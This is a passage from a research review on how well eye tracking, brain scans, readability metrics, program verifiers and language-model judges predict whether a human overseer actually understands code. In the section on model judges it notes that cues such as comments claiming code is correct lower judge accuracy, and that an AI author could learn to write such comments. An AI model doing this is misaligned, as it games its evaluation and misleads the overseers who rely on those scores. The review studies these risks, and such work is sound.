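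Medeiros and colleagues' own classifier reached 96.5 percent accuracy once they combined the two harder programs into one category. They used a demanding test, with people whose data was not in the training set. But the training data covered the same three programs, and distinguishing a 15-line program from two that are about three times as long may not require much information about understanding.

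These programs predict how difficult a task is or how experienced the reader is. None of the attempts in the review predicted whether a particular person had understood a particular piece of code. The closest result comes from a study Peitek describes, in which alpha waves increased in programmers who completed a task successfully. But researchers usually take more alpha to mean less effort, so the same signal might also come from someone who has stopped trying.

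### Equipment and samples

Eye trackers are the most practical of these tools. The tracker used to collect Horikawa and colleagues' data cost less than $200, although Su and colleagues used a more precise model that required a chin and forehead rest. Medeiros and colleagues needed about 45 minutes to prepare each person for EEG. People in an fMRI scanner have to lie still, and the fMRI study lost one participant's brain data because of head movements.

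Faulty recordings also reduce samples that are already small. Horikawa and colleagues had to discard 56 of 256 attempts, and Flint and colleagues lost 4 of their 26 participants because the eye tracker could not be calibrated for them. Most of the code in these studies fits on a single screen, but Abid, Bryant and colleagues had 5 experts and 13 novices summarise methods within large open-source Java projects. People reading research code usually move between files and look things up, which is closer to that set-up than to reading a snippet for 60 seconds in a scanner.

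### Effort and correctness

The scanner results show that, on average, code that takes more effort also produces more wrong answers. The relation is less clear when researchers compare people. In the study by Hao and colleagues, the more proficient programmers showed a somewhat higher load on the two harder programs than the others did. They also kept trying for longer and understood more, scoring about 3.7 on the multiplication program compared with 2.0 for the others. Part of this gap in understanding exists because the researchers took performance on these tasks into account when they formed the groups.

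Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2022), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*, found that better performers read code with less effort. They recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 37 people reading up to 32 Java snippets and ranked them by correct answers per minute. The best performers had shorter fixations, returned to the same words less often and had a lower cognitive load. This ranking depends partly on speed, so it favours people who spend less time looking. Common measures of experience predicted performance poorly, while people's estimates of their own ability predicted it better.

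The same experiment shows that people can read code quickly and still misunderstand it. Participants spent an average of 27 seconds on a snippet called SmallGauss, about half the average for all snippets, and only half of them answered correctly. A snippet that checks whether two words are anagrams took 102 seconds, and 87 percent got it right. Ranking these two snippets by reading time would have wrongly made SmallGauss the easier one to understand.

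In the reading-order replication, three snippets with disguised names each contained an unintended mistake. One created an object called `cjviij` and later used `cjviij1`, which did not exist, so the program could not run. Novices noticed such mistakes in 7 of 11 cases, and more experienced readers in only 2 of 7. There were too few cases for the difference to be statistically significant, but one experienced reader explained that people recognise an object by its name without checking every character, which may be why experienced readers missed the mistakes.

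An overseer could in the same way miss the leak in the training function discussed earlier. The line `mean, spread = stats(test_data)` looks routine, so a practised reader might glance at it and move on with no sign of effort. Someone who checked the line and knew that it should say `train_data` might pause there for longer. If eye tracking shows that an overseer never looked near the line, there is good reason to doubt that they checked it, but a fixation on the line is not evidence that they noticed the wrong data.

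## How well the scores predict measured understanding

Programmers commonly assume that code with good complexity or readability scores is easy to understand. Scalabrino and colleagues ran the broadest test of that assumption, comparing 121 metrics with how well 63 people understood 50 Java methods.

### A test of 121 metrics

Of the 121 metrics, 105 describe the code. They include cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's volume, the number of lines, the features of earlier readability models and the output of Scalabrino's readability model. Another 11 describe the documentation, and 5 describe the reader's experience or how widely programmers use the libraries in the code.

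A few of the new metrics address the problem in the `getCookie` example, where a reader may not know what a library call does. One measures a library class's popularity by counting how often about 57,000 Java projects import it. Another adds up the votes on "how to" questions about the class on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. If these questions have many votes, a confused reader can probably find help.

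The methods came from ten popular open-source systems, five from each. The researchers considered only methods of 30 to 70 lines, to avoid trivial and overwhelming ones, and used an algorithm to pick those that differed as much as possible on the metrics. The participants were 38 bachelor's students, 9 master's students, 3 PhD students and 13 professional developers. Each participant received eight methods, but some stopped early, which left 444 attempts, or about nine per method.

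Participants could open the other code that a method used and search the web, as they would at work. When they were ready, they pressed a button to say either that they understood the method or that they could not. If they said they understood it, the website hid the code and asked what a name in the method meant, what a call to another part of the system did, and why the method used a certain outside library. Actual understanding was the share of these three questions they answered correctly. Anyone who said they could not understand the method scored zero without seeing the questions.

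Because of that last rule, part of the score depends on the reader's own judgment, so the test is less independent of readers' opinions than it looks. The rule also prevented the study from detecting people who understood more than they thought they did.

None of the metrics predicted understanding well. The researchers first removed 48 that nearly duplicated others. Fifty-one of the remaining 73 had a Kendall's tau between -0.1 and 0.1 with every measure of understanding. The table shows the strongest correlation for each measure.

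| Measure | Metric with the strongest correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Reader says they understood | Length of the longest line | -0.13 |
| Reader says they understood | Reader's years of Java experience | 0.13 |
| Time before the reader says so | Irregular spacing of conditions | 0.11 |
| Share of correct answers | Shared vocabulary between blocks of code | -0.16 |
| Correct answers and time combined | Irregular spacing of conditions | -0.16 |
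| Deceptiveness | Layout of fixed values, such as numbers | 0.11 |

Scalabrino and colleagues expected methods whose parts use the same words to be easier to understand, but readers gave slightly fewer correct answers about them. This was the strongest of the many correlations, and since its sign is the opposite of what they expected, chance is a plausible explanation. Comparing two versions of the study supports this. Ten metrics had a tau above 0.1 with reading time in an earlier version with 324 attempts, but only one did with 444 attempts.

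The researchers also interviewed five experienced developers about four of the methods. All five mentioned the quality of names as a factor in understanding, and four mentioned readability and comments. Scalabrino and colleagues suggest that unreadable code may tire people over a working day without affecting how well they do on a single method. Developers may also be wrong about what helps them, as in the experiment with students who had little objection to the truncated decimal even though most of them misread it.

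### What combining the metrics adds

Metrics that predict understanding poorly on their own might predict it better in combination. A team led by Asher Trockman tested this on the earlier version of the data using LASSO, a form of regression that drops features that contribute little. According to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, the team found a small but significant correlation between code features and understanding, and thought that more data might lead to a useful metric.

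Trockman's model was built to separate attempts with at least two correct answers from the rest. Given one attempt of each kind, it scored the better one higher 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the larger data set and other kinds of model, Scalabrino and colleagues raised this to 72 percent. Their best model classified 67 percent of attempts correctly, whereas always choosing the more common category would be right about 51 percent of the time.

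Predicting the exact share of correct answers was harder. The best model's predictions correlated at 0.37 with the real scores, which leaves about 86 percent of the variation unexplained. The lowest average error was 0.29, or nearly one question out of three. A model that always predicted one correct answer out of three would have an average error of about 0.34, so all the metrics together reduced the error by only 0.05. Predictions of reading time were off by about two minutes on average, while the average reading time was less than two and a half minutes.

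Even these results may overstate how well the models would predict understanding of code that no one has been tested on. The researchers checked each model by leaving out one attempt at a time and training on the other 443. Those usually included about eight attempts by other people at the same method, so a model could learn that a particular method was hard without learning what makes methods hard. A tool that scored new research code would have no earlier attempts to learn from.

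Trockman's reanalysis shows that the metrics contain some information about understanding, but too little to predict whether an overseer will understand a given piece of code.

### Readers who think they have understood

Readers' own statements were also unreliable. *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2025) gives the full distribution of answers for 440 of the attempts. In 136 of these, the reader said they could not understand the method. The table covers the other 304, in which the reader claimed to understand it.

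| Correct answers | Attempts | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 77 | 25% |
| Two | 138 | 45% |
| One | 72 | 24% |
| None | 17 | 6% |

The rate of deceptiveness depends on how many questions a reader can miss and still count as understanding the code. Readers missed at least one question in 227 of the attempts where they claimed to understand, or three-quarters, and at least two in 89, or 29 percent.

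Scalabrino and colleagues argue that a reader must know all three answers to have fully understood a method. But one of their questions was like "what does CMS mean?", and a reader may miss an abbreviation and still follow the code. Other readers may have forgotten a detail once the website hid the method. The looser standard allows one such mistake, and nearly a third of the claims to understand still fail it. An overseer's claim to understand a program is therefore weak evidence of how they would do on a test.

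The interviews show how such mistakes happen. Three of the five developers said they had understood `processChar`, a method from an expense-tracking app. When the interviewers asked for a precise description, one of the three realised he did not know why it contained a loop. Two of the five thought its names were too abstract. Four developers gave up on a method that deletes part of a database. One of them still called it understandable, explaining that he had grasped it roughly and would need more time because he did not know the system.

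A score that predicted deceptiveness could help readers recognize when to distrust their own confidence. In Scalabrino and colleagues' study, the best model found about half of the attempts in which a confident reader missed two or more questions, and only about three in ten of its warnings were right. De Silva and colleagues trained six kinds of model on the same task. On average, none did better than always predicting that the reader is not deceived.

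### Cognitive Complexity in ten studies

Muñoz Barón and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about SonarSource's Cognitive Complexity, which was not among the 121 metrics. They searched the literature for experiments on understanding code and found 56 relevant papers. These yielded only ten usable data sets, because several papers described the same experiment and others lacked the code or the results.

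The ten data sets cover 427 snippets and about 24,000 evaluations. They include Scalabrino's 50 methods, the atoms of confusion, the range-checking snippets by Ajami and colleagues, and the experiment on variable names by Hofmeister and colleagues. About half of the evaluations are the readability ratings that Buse and Weimer collected from students.

For each snippet, the researchers averaged the results of everyone who had read it. They correlated these averages with Cognitive Complexity within each study, converted the correlations to Pearson's r and combined them.

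| Measure | Studies | Snippets | Combined correlation | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | -0.03 to 0.94 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | -0.10 to 0.68 |
| Ratings of ease | 4 | 203 | -0.29 | -0.57 to -0.04 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | -0.13 | -0.52 to 0.57 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | -0.20 to 0.20 |

If Cognitive Complexity works, people should take longer to understand code that it scores as more complex, rate that code lower and answer fewer questions about it correctly. The results for time and ratings fit this. Muñoz Barón and colleagues call it the first purely code-based metric that research has validated as reflecting some aspects of understandability.

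The correlation with correct answers is much weaker, and the studies contradict one another. In one, readers did considerably better on code with higher scores, with a correlation of 0.57. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people spend more time on difficult code, so their answers stay correct. That would explain a correlation near zero, but not this one. The result for brain activity comes from a single study with 12 snippets and is too imprecise to count for or against the metric.

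The correlation with time partly reflects the tasks readers were given. In four of the nine studies that measured time, which together used 201 of the 327 snippets, readers had to work out what the code would output. In the exam results described earlier, complexity metrics correlated with success at this kind of task but not with success at explaining what code was for.

The meta-analysis also does not show that Cognitive Complexity predicts understandability better than older, simpler scores. Lavazza, Abualkishik and colleagues (2022) compared them and concluded that Cognitive Complexity does not appear to be a significant improvement.

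### Individual readers and averages

Scalabrino and colleagues found no correlation above 0.16, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 for time. A small part of the gap comes from the different scales, since a tau of 0.16 corresponds to a Pearson's r of about 0.25. A larger part probably comes from averaging, because Scalabrino and colleagues tried to predict the result of each attempt, and Muñoz Barón and colleagues the average result for each snippet.

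In the published figures for Scalabrino's methods, the variance (average squared distance from the mean) in the share of correct answers was about 0.14 across all attempts and 0.13 among people who read the same method. Lasting differences between the methods therefore account for only about 0.01 of the total, or roughly 7 percent.

The same calculation gives about 0.02 for differences between readers, because the variance among one person's results was 0.12. Most of the variation comes from chance, which has a large effect on a test with only three questions, and from how well a particular reader's knowledge matches a particular method. For example, the method with the most varied results sets up a dialect of SQL, a language for querying databases, and three of the five interviewed developers said that understanding the method takes a good knowledge of such dialects.

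A code metric gives a method the same score no matter who reads it, so it can predict only the 7 percent of the variance in individual results that comes from differences between methods. Even a metric that measured the methods' difficulty perfectly would have a correlation of only √(0.01/0.14), or about 0.27, with those results.

Statisticians call this effect attenuation. If two things have a true correlation of *r*, noise in the measurements reduces the correlation that researchers observe to

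$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where *R* is the reliability of each measure, meaning the share of its variance that is not noise. A tool that counts branches gets the same number every time, so its reliability is 1. For the test, the reliability is about 0.07 with one reader per method and rises as researchers average over more readers, according to the formula given earlier for Cronbach's alpha. The table shows what they would observe for a metric with a true correlation of 0.5.

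| Readers per method | Reliability of the test result | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 121 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

The published variances have only two decimal places, so the reliability for one reader could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.11. Still, the same metric could look useless in one analysis and moderately good in another, and both analyses could be correct. The better result is relevant to a company that wants to know which parts of its code are hardest for its programmers on average, while the worse result is relevant to someone who wants to know whether a particular overseer will understand a particular program.

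Information about the reader should improve the predictions, but what is available so far is crude. When Scalabrino and colleagues added each person's status as a student or professional to their models, the best correlation with correct answers rose by only 0.02. They recommend measuring what readers know about specific topics, such as a certain library, instead of their years of experience.

### Narrow samples and different measures

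Noise does not explain everything. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over readers for correct answers too, and the combined correlation was still only -0.13.

One further cause is that experimenters choose snippets from a narrow range. Suppose that length has a correlation of *r* = 0.6 with difficulty across all code, and that an experiment uses snippets whose lengths have only half the usual spread, so *u* = 0.5. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the experiment is

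$$r_{\text{narrow}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}} = \frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.73}} \approx 0.35$$

Scalabrino and colleagues' limit of 30 to 70 lines would have this effect on the number of lines and on any metric that rises with length. It is a weaker explanation for the other metrics' results, because their algorithm chose methods that differed as much as possible. In the meta-analysis, almost all the code had low Cognitive Complexity. The median was 3 or less in seven of the ten data sets, and only two contained any snippet above 15, the level at which SonarSource's tool reports a function as too complex. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about the functions that the tool is meant to flag.

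The other cause is that time, ratings and correct answers measure different things. The code that takes longest to read doesn't always cause the most errors. People read SmallGauss quickly, for example, but often got it wrong. A metric can't correlate strongly with both time and correctness if the two rank the same code differently. Muñoz Barón and colleagues kept the measures separate because they found no conclusive evidence of how the measures relate or which are valid.

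### Predicting which of two snippets is easier

De Silva and colleagues proposed a different task, in which models receive two snippets and predict which one people understand better, or that there is no difference. They argue that comparison hides much of the noise in individual results and suits common jobs such as checking whether a rewritten function is clearer than the original.

The researchers used Scalabrino's 50 methods and Buse and Weimer's 100 snippets. Each model received 84 features of each snippet, such as its length, nesting and comments. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model to predict results for single snippets. They scored all the models on a scale from 0 to 1 that here behaves much like the share of correct predictions. The baseline is the better of two simple rules: always giving the same answer, or guessing at random in proportion to how common each answer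 is. The table gives the baseline, the best kind of model and the gain.

| What the model predicts | One snippet | Gain | Two snippets | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of readers | 0.629 → 0.661 | 5% | 0.440 → 0.841 | 91% |
| Deceptiveness (strict), average of readers | 0.507 → 0.677 | 33% | 0.382 → 0.908 | 138% |
| Readability rating, average of readers | 0.395 → 0.422 | 7% | 0.487 → 0.831 | 71% |
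| Correct answers, individual reader | 0.277 → 0.340 | 23% | 0.343 → 0.598 | 75% |

Across all the measures, 97 percent of the models that compared snippets by average results beat the baseline, while 49 percent of those that judged single snippets did. When the predictions were about individual readers, three of the six kinds of model did worse than the baseline both at predicting which of two methods a person would claim to understand and at predicting which one that person would wrongly claim to understand, by the strict standard.

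The percentage gains exaggerate the contrast somewhat. A perfect model would show a gain of 162 percent over a baseline of 0.382, but only 59 percent over a baseline of 0.629. De Silva and colleagues used gains because raw scores for two different tasks are not comparable, but gains with different upper limits are not fully comparable either.

A more serious problem is that the models may have learned about these particular snippets rather than what makes code understandable. De Silva and colleagues paired every method with every method, in both orders, making 2,500 pairs. They describe dividing the pairs at random into ten parts and using each part once for testing, but they don't mention keeping pairs that share a method in the same part. If they did not, nearly every method in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs. Each method occurs in 99 of the 2,500 pairs, and on average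 about 89 of these would be in the training data.

A model can exploit this without learning anything about clarity. Suppose readers understood method A better than B, and B better than C. If the training data contains those two pairs and the test data contains A with C, the answer follows from the ranking. In about nine cases out of ten, the training data would also contain the test pair in reverse order, which gives the answer directly.

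The pairs also include each method paired with itself, where the answer is always "no difference". These self-pairs matter little for the average results, where they make up 2 percent of the data, but they make up 13 percent of the pairs (440 of 3,323) for individual readers of Scalabrino's methods.

The scores suggest that the models memorised something. With about nine readers per method, the reliability of the average result is around 0.41, so the order of many pairs is due to chance. If the results are normally distributed, someone who knew the true difficulty of every method would predict the observed order correctly in only about 72 percent of pairs. The best model scored 0.841, above that limit. A model could exceed the limit by learning from the training pairs which methods happened to do well with these readers, but that would not help it predict results for other code or other people.

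A fairer test would hold out whole methods, for example by training a model on all pairs among 45 methods and testing it on pairs among the other five. Until someone runs such a test, the high scores are not good evidence that a model can compare two programs it has never seen. Even a model that passed would only rank programs, and an overseer might not understand the higher-ranked one.

### Warnings from program verifiers

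Most of the metrics so far describe the text or structure of code, not what happens when it runs. A verifier analyses a program's behaviour and tries to prove that certain faults can't occur, such as using a missing value or reading past the end of a list. If it can't find a proof, it issues a warning, even if the code is safe. Such false warnings might indicate that people also find the code hard to reason about.

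De Silva and colleagues give the example of code that reads an item from a list. The code can first check with an `if` that the position exists, or it can read the item without checking and catch the error if the position doesn't exist. Both versions work, but the second is harder to follow, and few verifiers can analyze it. Another common cause of difficulty is an assumption that the author never wrote down, such as that another part of the program has already checked the position. Both the verifier and the human reader then have to find the reason the code is safe.

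In *On the Relationship between Code Verifiability and Understandability*, Feldman, Kellogg and Chaparro (2023) ran four verifiers on 211 Java snippets from six earlier studies and compared the number of warnings with 20 measures of how well people had understood the code. As expected, code with more warnings tended to be harder for people to understand, but the combined correlation was small (r = 0.23). They concluded that measuring understandability may require reasoning about what code means as well as how it is written.

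A weak correlation can still be useful if it adds something that other metrics lack. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (*Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction*, 2026) tested whether verifier warnings do this, using the two largest data sets from the earlier study, Scalabrino's and Buse and Weimer's. They trained models on features of the code and the reader, then trained the same kinds of model with the number of warnings as an extra feature.

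The warnings made no meaningful difference. Between 10 and 13 of the 30 combinations of model and measure improved, depending on the scoring method, and most of these improvements were small enough to be due to chance. The largest was 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using each verifier's warnings separately did not help much either.

De Silva and colleagues point out that Feldman's team had found a small correlation between verifier warnings and Buse and Weimer's readability ratings, but none between warnings and actual understanding or readers' claims to have understood. When De Silva and colleagues reran the verifiers, they also found errors in the earlier counts, mostly because some warnings were about placeholder code rather than the methods under study.

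A count of warnings is a crude summary of what a verifier finds, and De Silva and colleagues suggest trying the types of warning or the facts the tool proves instead. Either might predict understanding better, but both are limited to the properties that verifiers check. The data leak in the training function doesn't leave a value missing or read past the end of a list, so it would give a similar verifier for Python nothing new to warn about.

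## Language models as judges, simulated readers and writers of readable code

Language models are now used to rate the readability of code, to predict how people will respond to it, and to write it. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model may match people's ratings without predicting their mistakes, and it may write code that scores well but is no easier to understand.

### Models as judges

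Researchers use a language model as a judge by putting code in a prompt and asking for a score, or for the better of two versions. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) identifies 42 software engineering studies that had used model judges by August 2025, 27 of them to assess generated code. The main attraction is that model judges require less time, money and specialist knowledge than human evaluation. The paper cites a survey in which 84 percent of software engineering researchers agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mostly because of these demands.

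Model judges can detect difficulties that older readability models miss. Wang and Barr (2026), in *Back to the Future*, give the example of a short program that works out the day of the week. It encodes a number for each month in a string and recovers the numbers from the character codes. All five developers who rated it gave it 1 out of 5. Four established readability models ranked it between the 74th and 92nd percentiles of 1,100 samples, but DS-V4-Pro, a language model that rated the code directly, identified it as difficult.

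Wang and Barr also made real code worse in 13 controlled ways and checked whether each method lowered its score. GPT-6.1 Sol lowered its score for about 95 percent of the Java changes and 93 percent of the Python ones, compared with roughly 80 and 68 percent for Dorn's model. This is easier than matching people's ratings, because the score only has to move in the right direction after a known change. The result is also meaningful only if each change does make the code harder to read. Wang and Barr report that models such as GPT-6.1 overrate code with subtle defects, because they rely on a general summary of the code and give too little weight to combinations of problems.

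Wang and Barr's own method, BTTF, uses language models as measuring instruments instead of asking for their verdict. It relies largely on surprisal, which is

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

where *p* is the probability a model gave to the next piece of text after reading the code before it. A name with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. BTTF combines five measures of this kind with four simple counts, such as the length of the longest line, and two measures of how closely the names and operations are related in meaning.

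Wang and Barr tested BTTF on collections left out of training, and its scores had an average Spearman correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings. The strongest method they compared it with reached about 0.54. The test may slightly overstate BTTF's performance, because they had used all six collections to choose its 11 features.

Unlike a count of lines or branches, surprisal could change because of the data leak in the training function described earlier. Suppose a model gives `train_data` a probability of 1/2 in the second line and `test_data` a probability of 1/8. The leak then adds 2 bits of surprisal at that name. But names occur 35 times in the function, so the average surprisal per name rises by only 0.06 bits. A tool that highlighted surprising words might draw an overseer's attention to the line, but the leak would be hard to detect from a single score for the function.

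### Agreement and stability

A language-model judge can match human ratings only as far as those ratings are stable, and the students who rated Buse and Weimer's snippets agreed little with one another, though better instructions may help. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, rejected an existing collection of ratings of code summaries because its raters barely agreed on whether a summary covered the code's content. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.2.

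Crupi and colleagues then gave nine experienced judges detailed guidelines and a new set of summaries. Alpha rose to 0.81 for Java and 0.69 for Python, but was only 0.62 and 0.56 for ratings of how easy the summaries were to read and understand. The summaries and judges had also changed, so the guidelines may not account for the whole improvement.

A language model can judge the same code differently when asked again. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), 9 to 15 percent of assessments changed when the researchers repeated them. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) describes a benchmark by Ouédraogo's team in which ten models made 1.4 million readability assessments. Prompts based on what developers care about led the models to cover more aspects of readability, but also made their scores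 more variable.

Irrelevant cues can shift a model's verdict, much as an invented score shifted people's ratings in the anchoring experiments. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked models to pick the better of two pieces of code and added one cue at a time to the prompt, such as an appeal to authority or a hint that one candidate was a refined version. Several cues made the models more likely to choose the option the cue favoured. When a GPT-based judge chose between software tests, a distracting cue lowered its accuracy from 77 to 63 percent.

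That experiment had a right answer, so the researchers could see the damage. A similar shift in readability scores would be harder to detect because readability has no right answer. Some cues can also appear in the code itself. Van de Wetering and colleagues describe a study by Moon's team in which features such as a claim that the code was correct reduced judges' accuracy by up to 26.7 percentage points. An AI author whose work goes to a model judge could learn to write comments of that kind.

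### Predicting what people will answer

Unlike a judge, a simulated reader has to predict what a person would answer, including the wrong answers. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, by Lehmen and colleagues, tests a model called Centaur in this role. Another team made Centaur by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on data from 160 psychology experiments, such as memory tests and games of chance. None of the experiments involved understanding programs.

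Lehmen and colleagues used data from nine earlier studies of code comprehension, including Buse and Weimer's ratings, the range-checking snippets by Ajami and colleagues, and the atoms of confusion. For each participant, they wrote a prompt with the instructions, the code and the answers that person had given so far. The model then assigned probabilities to possible next answers. The measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood,

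$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the answer the person actually chose. Lower values are better. An average NLL of 1.63 means that the model typically gave the real answer a probability of e^(-1.63), or about 20 percent.

The table shows six of the nine studies. The last column converts Centaur's average into a typical probability in this way.

| What people did | Llama 3.1 | Centaur | Typical probability (Centaur) |
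|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted the output of range-checking snippets | 0.89 | 0.81 | 44% |
| Rated the readability of Buse and Weimer's snippets | 1.56 | 1.40 | 25% |
| Predicted the output of tiny programs, with and without atoms of confusion | 1.55 | 1.32 | 27% |
| Worked out the output of contest-winning programs | 4.24 | 4.16 | 2% |
| Compared versions of code with and without confusing patterns | 1.56 | 1.62 | 20% |
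| Mostly judged whether snippets were similar, yes or no | 0.62 | 0.46 | 63% |
| All nine studies | 1.85 | 1.63 | 20% |

Centaur predicted people's answers significantly better than Llama in seven of the nine studies. The two models did not differ significantly on the contest-winning programs, and Centaur did slightly worse when people compared versions of code. Centaur's overall advantage had an effect size of 0.17, below the usual threshold for a small effect.

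Centaur's NLL of 1.40 on the ratings of Buse and Weimer's snippets is also only a little better than the 1.61 you would get by giving each of the five possible ratings a probability of 20 percent. These ratings make up nearly half of all the answers, so the overall average depends heavily on students' opinions of readability. Lehmen and colleagues compared Centaur only with Llama, not with a simpler rule such as predicting each answer from how often people gave it.

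The researchers removed parts of the prompt to find the source of Centaur's advantage. Removing the person's earlier answers increased the advantage from 0.17 to 0.43, so Llama had depended on those answers more. Removing either the code or the task description reduced it to about 0.13, so Centaur had made somewhat better use of both. Even with all three removed, Centaur stayed closer to people's answers than Llama did, probably because its training had made it more likely to predict very short responses.

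Removing only the code made little difference to how well either model predicted Buse and Weimer's ratings. The models could apparently predict almost as well from the student's previous ratings. But a tool for assessing new code has to tell one program from another for readers whose ratings nobody has collected.

These models may be better suited to predicting test results, because removing the code did sharply reduce their performance in most of the studies where people worked out a program's output. However, Lehmen and colleagues left out tasks with long written answers, so they did not test whether Centaur can predict how well someone would explain a program's purpose. Centaur also can't predict how long a reader would take.

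### Do the same patterns confuse people and models?

Another way to simulate a reader is to give a model the comprehension task and treat its errors as a sign that people may also misread the code. This works only if models and people tend to misread the same code. Van de Wetering and colleagues examined whether they do in a pilot study with C++ code from three widely used libraries. They made pairs of snippets that did the same thing, one with an atom of confusion and one without, and asked free versions of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot to predict the output. They also tested Gemini.

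The pilot used five pairs of snippets for each atom. Numbers in base 8, the worst atom for people in the original C experiment, also caused the models the most trouble. ChatGPT's score fell from 5 correct answers to 2, and Copilot's from 5 to 4. Leaving out the braces after an `if` lowered each model's score by one. But three atoms known to confuse people had no visible effect on any of the models. One was the order in which C++ evaluates "and" and "or", which the programmer in the think-aloud study misunderstood. With so few pairs, the pilot could easily have missed a moderate effect.

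The models did even better at explaining the code. Their explanations were correct for nearly every pattern, with or without the atom. The exception was again base 8, where accuracy fell to 90 percent because the models treated the numbers as base 10.

If a model understands code that misleads people, its success is no evidence that an overseer will understand the code too. A team that used the model to screen programs would approve the patterns that people misread. A model that struggled with code people understand would instead raise false alarms and lead programmers to rewrite code that nobody finds difficult. Stronger models are likely to make the first problem worse, because they make fewer mistakes of any kind while human readers do not improve.

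A model's surprise may be more informative than its answers. According to van de Wetering and colleagues, *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* found that models' surprise peaked at about the same places in confusing code as people's brain and eye responses did. A model could therefore help locate code that people find confusing, even if it gives the right answer. Its surprise would not predict which wrong answer a person would give, or whether they would notice their mistake.

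In all three studies of confusing code that Lehmen and colleagues used, Llama gained more than Centaur from seeing the code. They suggest that the psychology experiments contained little that resembles how people process confusing code, and that training on data about it might help.

### How AI-written code scores

Studies often use a readability score to compare code written by language models with code written by people. For the largest such comparison covered here, *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) collected 2,735 Python tasks with solutions that people had written before 2022. Of these, 1,000 came from open-source projects and 1,735 from LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles. Five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.6, wrote their own solutions.

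Overall, AI-written and human-written code scored about the same. The AI version scored higher in 57 percent of comparisons for the open-source tasks and in 51 percent for the puzzles. The difference was small, but it was statistically significant because there were more than 13,000 pairs. GPT-5's puzzle solutions scored lower than people's on average.

No one read most of this code; the scores came from an assessment model that Ye and colleagues had trained on Dorn's 360 samples, using features from the readability models described earlier. Its best version correctly classified 77.5 percent of those samples as readable or not. The result therefore means that AI-written and human code received similar scores from a model trained on people's judgments of other code, made years ago. A small difference in such scores is weak evidence of what today's readers would prefer and no evidence of what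 they would understand.

Two of the researchers also read 1,000 pairs of solutions, each pairing a human solution with the highest-scoring of the five AI versions for the same task. They looked for problems in the lower-scoring solution of each pair. Lower-scoring human solutions most often lacked comments or had an inconsistent style. The most common problem in lower-scoring AI solutions was needless complexity, followed by comments that repeated what the code made clear.

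AI-written code also had three problems not on the researchers' original list. It called unfamiliar library functions without explaining them, used several variables for the same purpose, and added blank lines that separated nothing meaningful. Unexplained library calls are what make the `getCookie` example difficult, and extra blank lines can even raise a readability score, as they do with Posnett and colleagues' formula.

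These differences matter when an organisation uses one score for both kinds of code. Missing comments leave an overseer without information, while redundant comments make it harder to find the few that matter. The two faults could lower a score by the same amount but need different remedies. The comparison can also miss problems that the assessment model overlooked, because the researchers looked for problems only in the version it had scored lower.

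Ye and colleagues then tested whether better prompts raise the scores. Adding a description of the desired style, or a list of things to avoid, helped when the prompt otherwise contained only the task. When the prompt was already detailed, only removing the function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, changed the scores significantly. The contents of the prompt explained less than 30 percent of the variation in scores.

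### Rewriting code to make it more readable

A team can also ask a model to improve existing code. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) gave GPT-5.1 230 Java files from a teaching collection and asked it to "refactor this code for improved readability", meaning to reorganise it without changing what it does. They fed each result back to the model with the same request, for five rounds. They also started from versions with meaningless names and comments, and from versions with no comments.

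The model changed less of the code in later rounds. Only 45 percent of the lines in the original files stayed the same in the first round, compared with 92 percent in the fifth. The versions with meaningless names and those without comments followed the same pattern, and all three versions ended up with similar structures. On average, the files grew from about 56 lines of code to 73, and from 3 methods to 6.

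Peitek and colleagues suggest that the model has an internal idea of what readable code looks like. The convergence shows that its preferences are consistent, but they may not match what helps people. The researchers did not directly measure whether the code became more readable, but they had the impression that it did from the samples they looked at.

Some of the changes could hurt readers. With the general prompt, the model removed almost all comments within the code. Such comments may record why a programmer made a choice or how an earlier fault was fixed. When the prompt stressed naming, the model kept changing names, and this still affected about a fifth of the lines in later rounds. Overseers who had learned the names in one version would have to learn new ones in the next.

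Rewriting also introduced a few faults. The researchers ran the available tests on 154 of the files, and the share that passed fell by less than one percentage point per round. Most of the failures they inspected involved unusual cases, such as empty input. An overseer who relied on knowing the earlier version could easily miss such a change.

### Steering a model towards readable code

Instead of changing the prompt, one can change the model's internal activity while it writes. Gao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering*, did this for three properties: many comments, clear names and low cyclomatic complexity. They showed a model pairs of programs that differed in one property and recorded the difference in its internal state, which is a long list of numbers. From many such differences they extracted a typical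 direction *d* for each property. They then added the three directions to the state *h* in chosen layers of the model:

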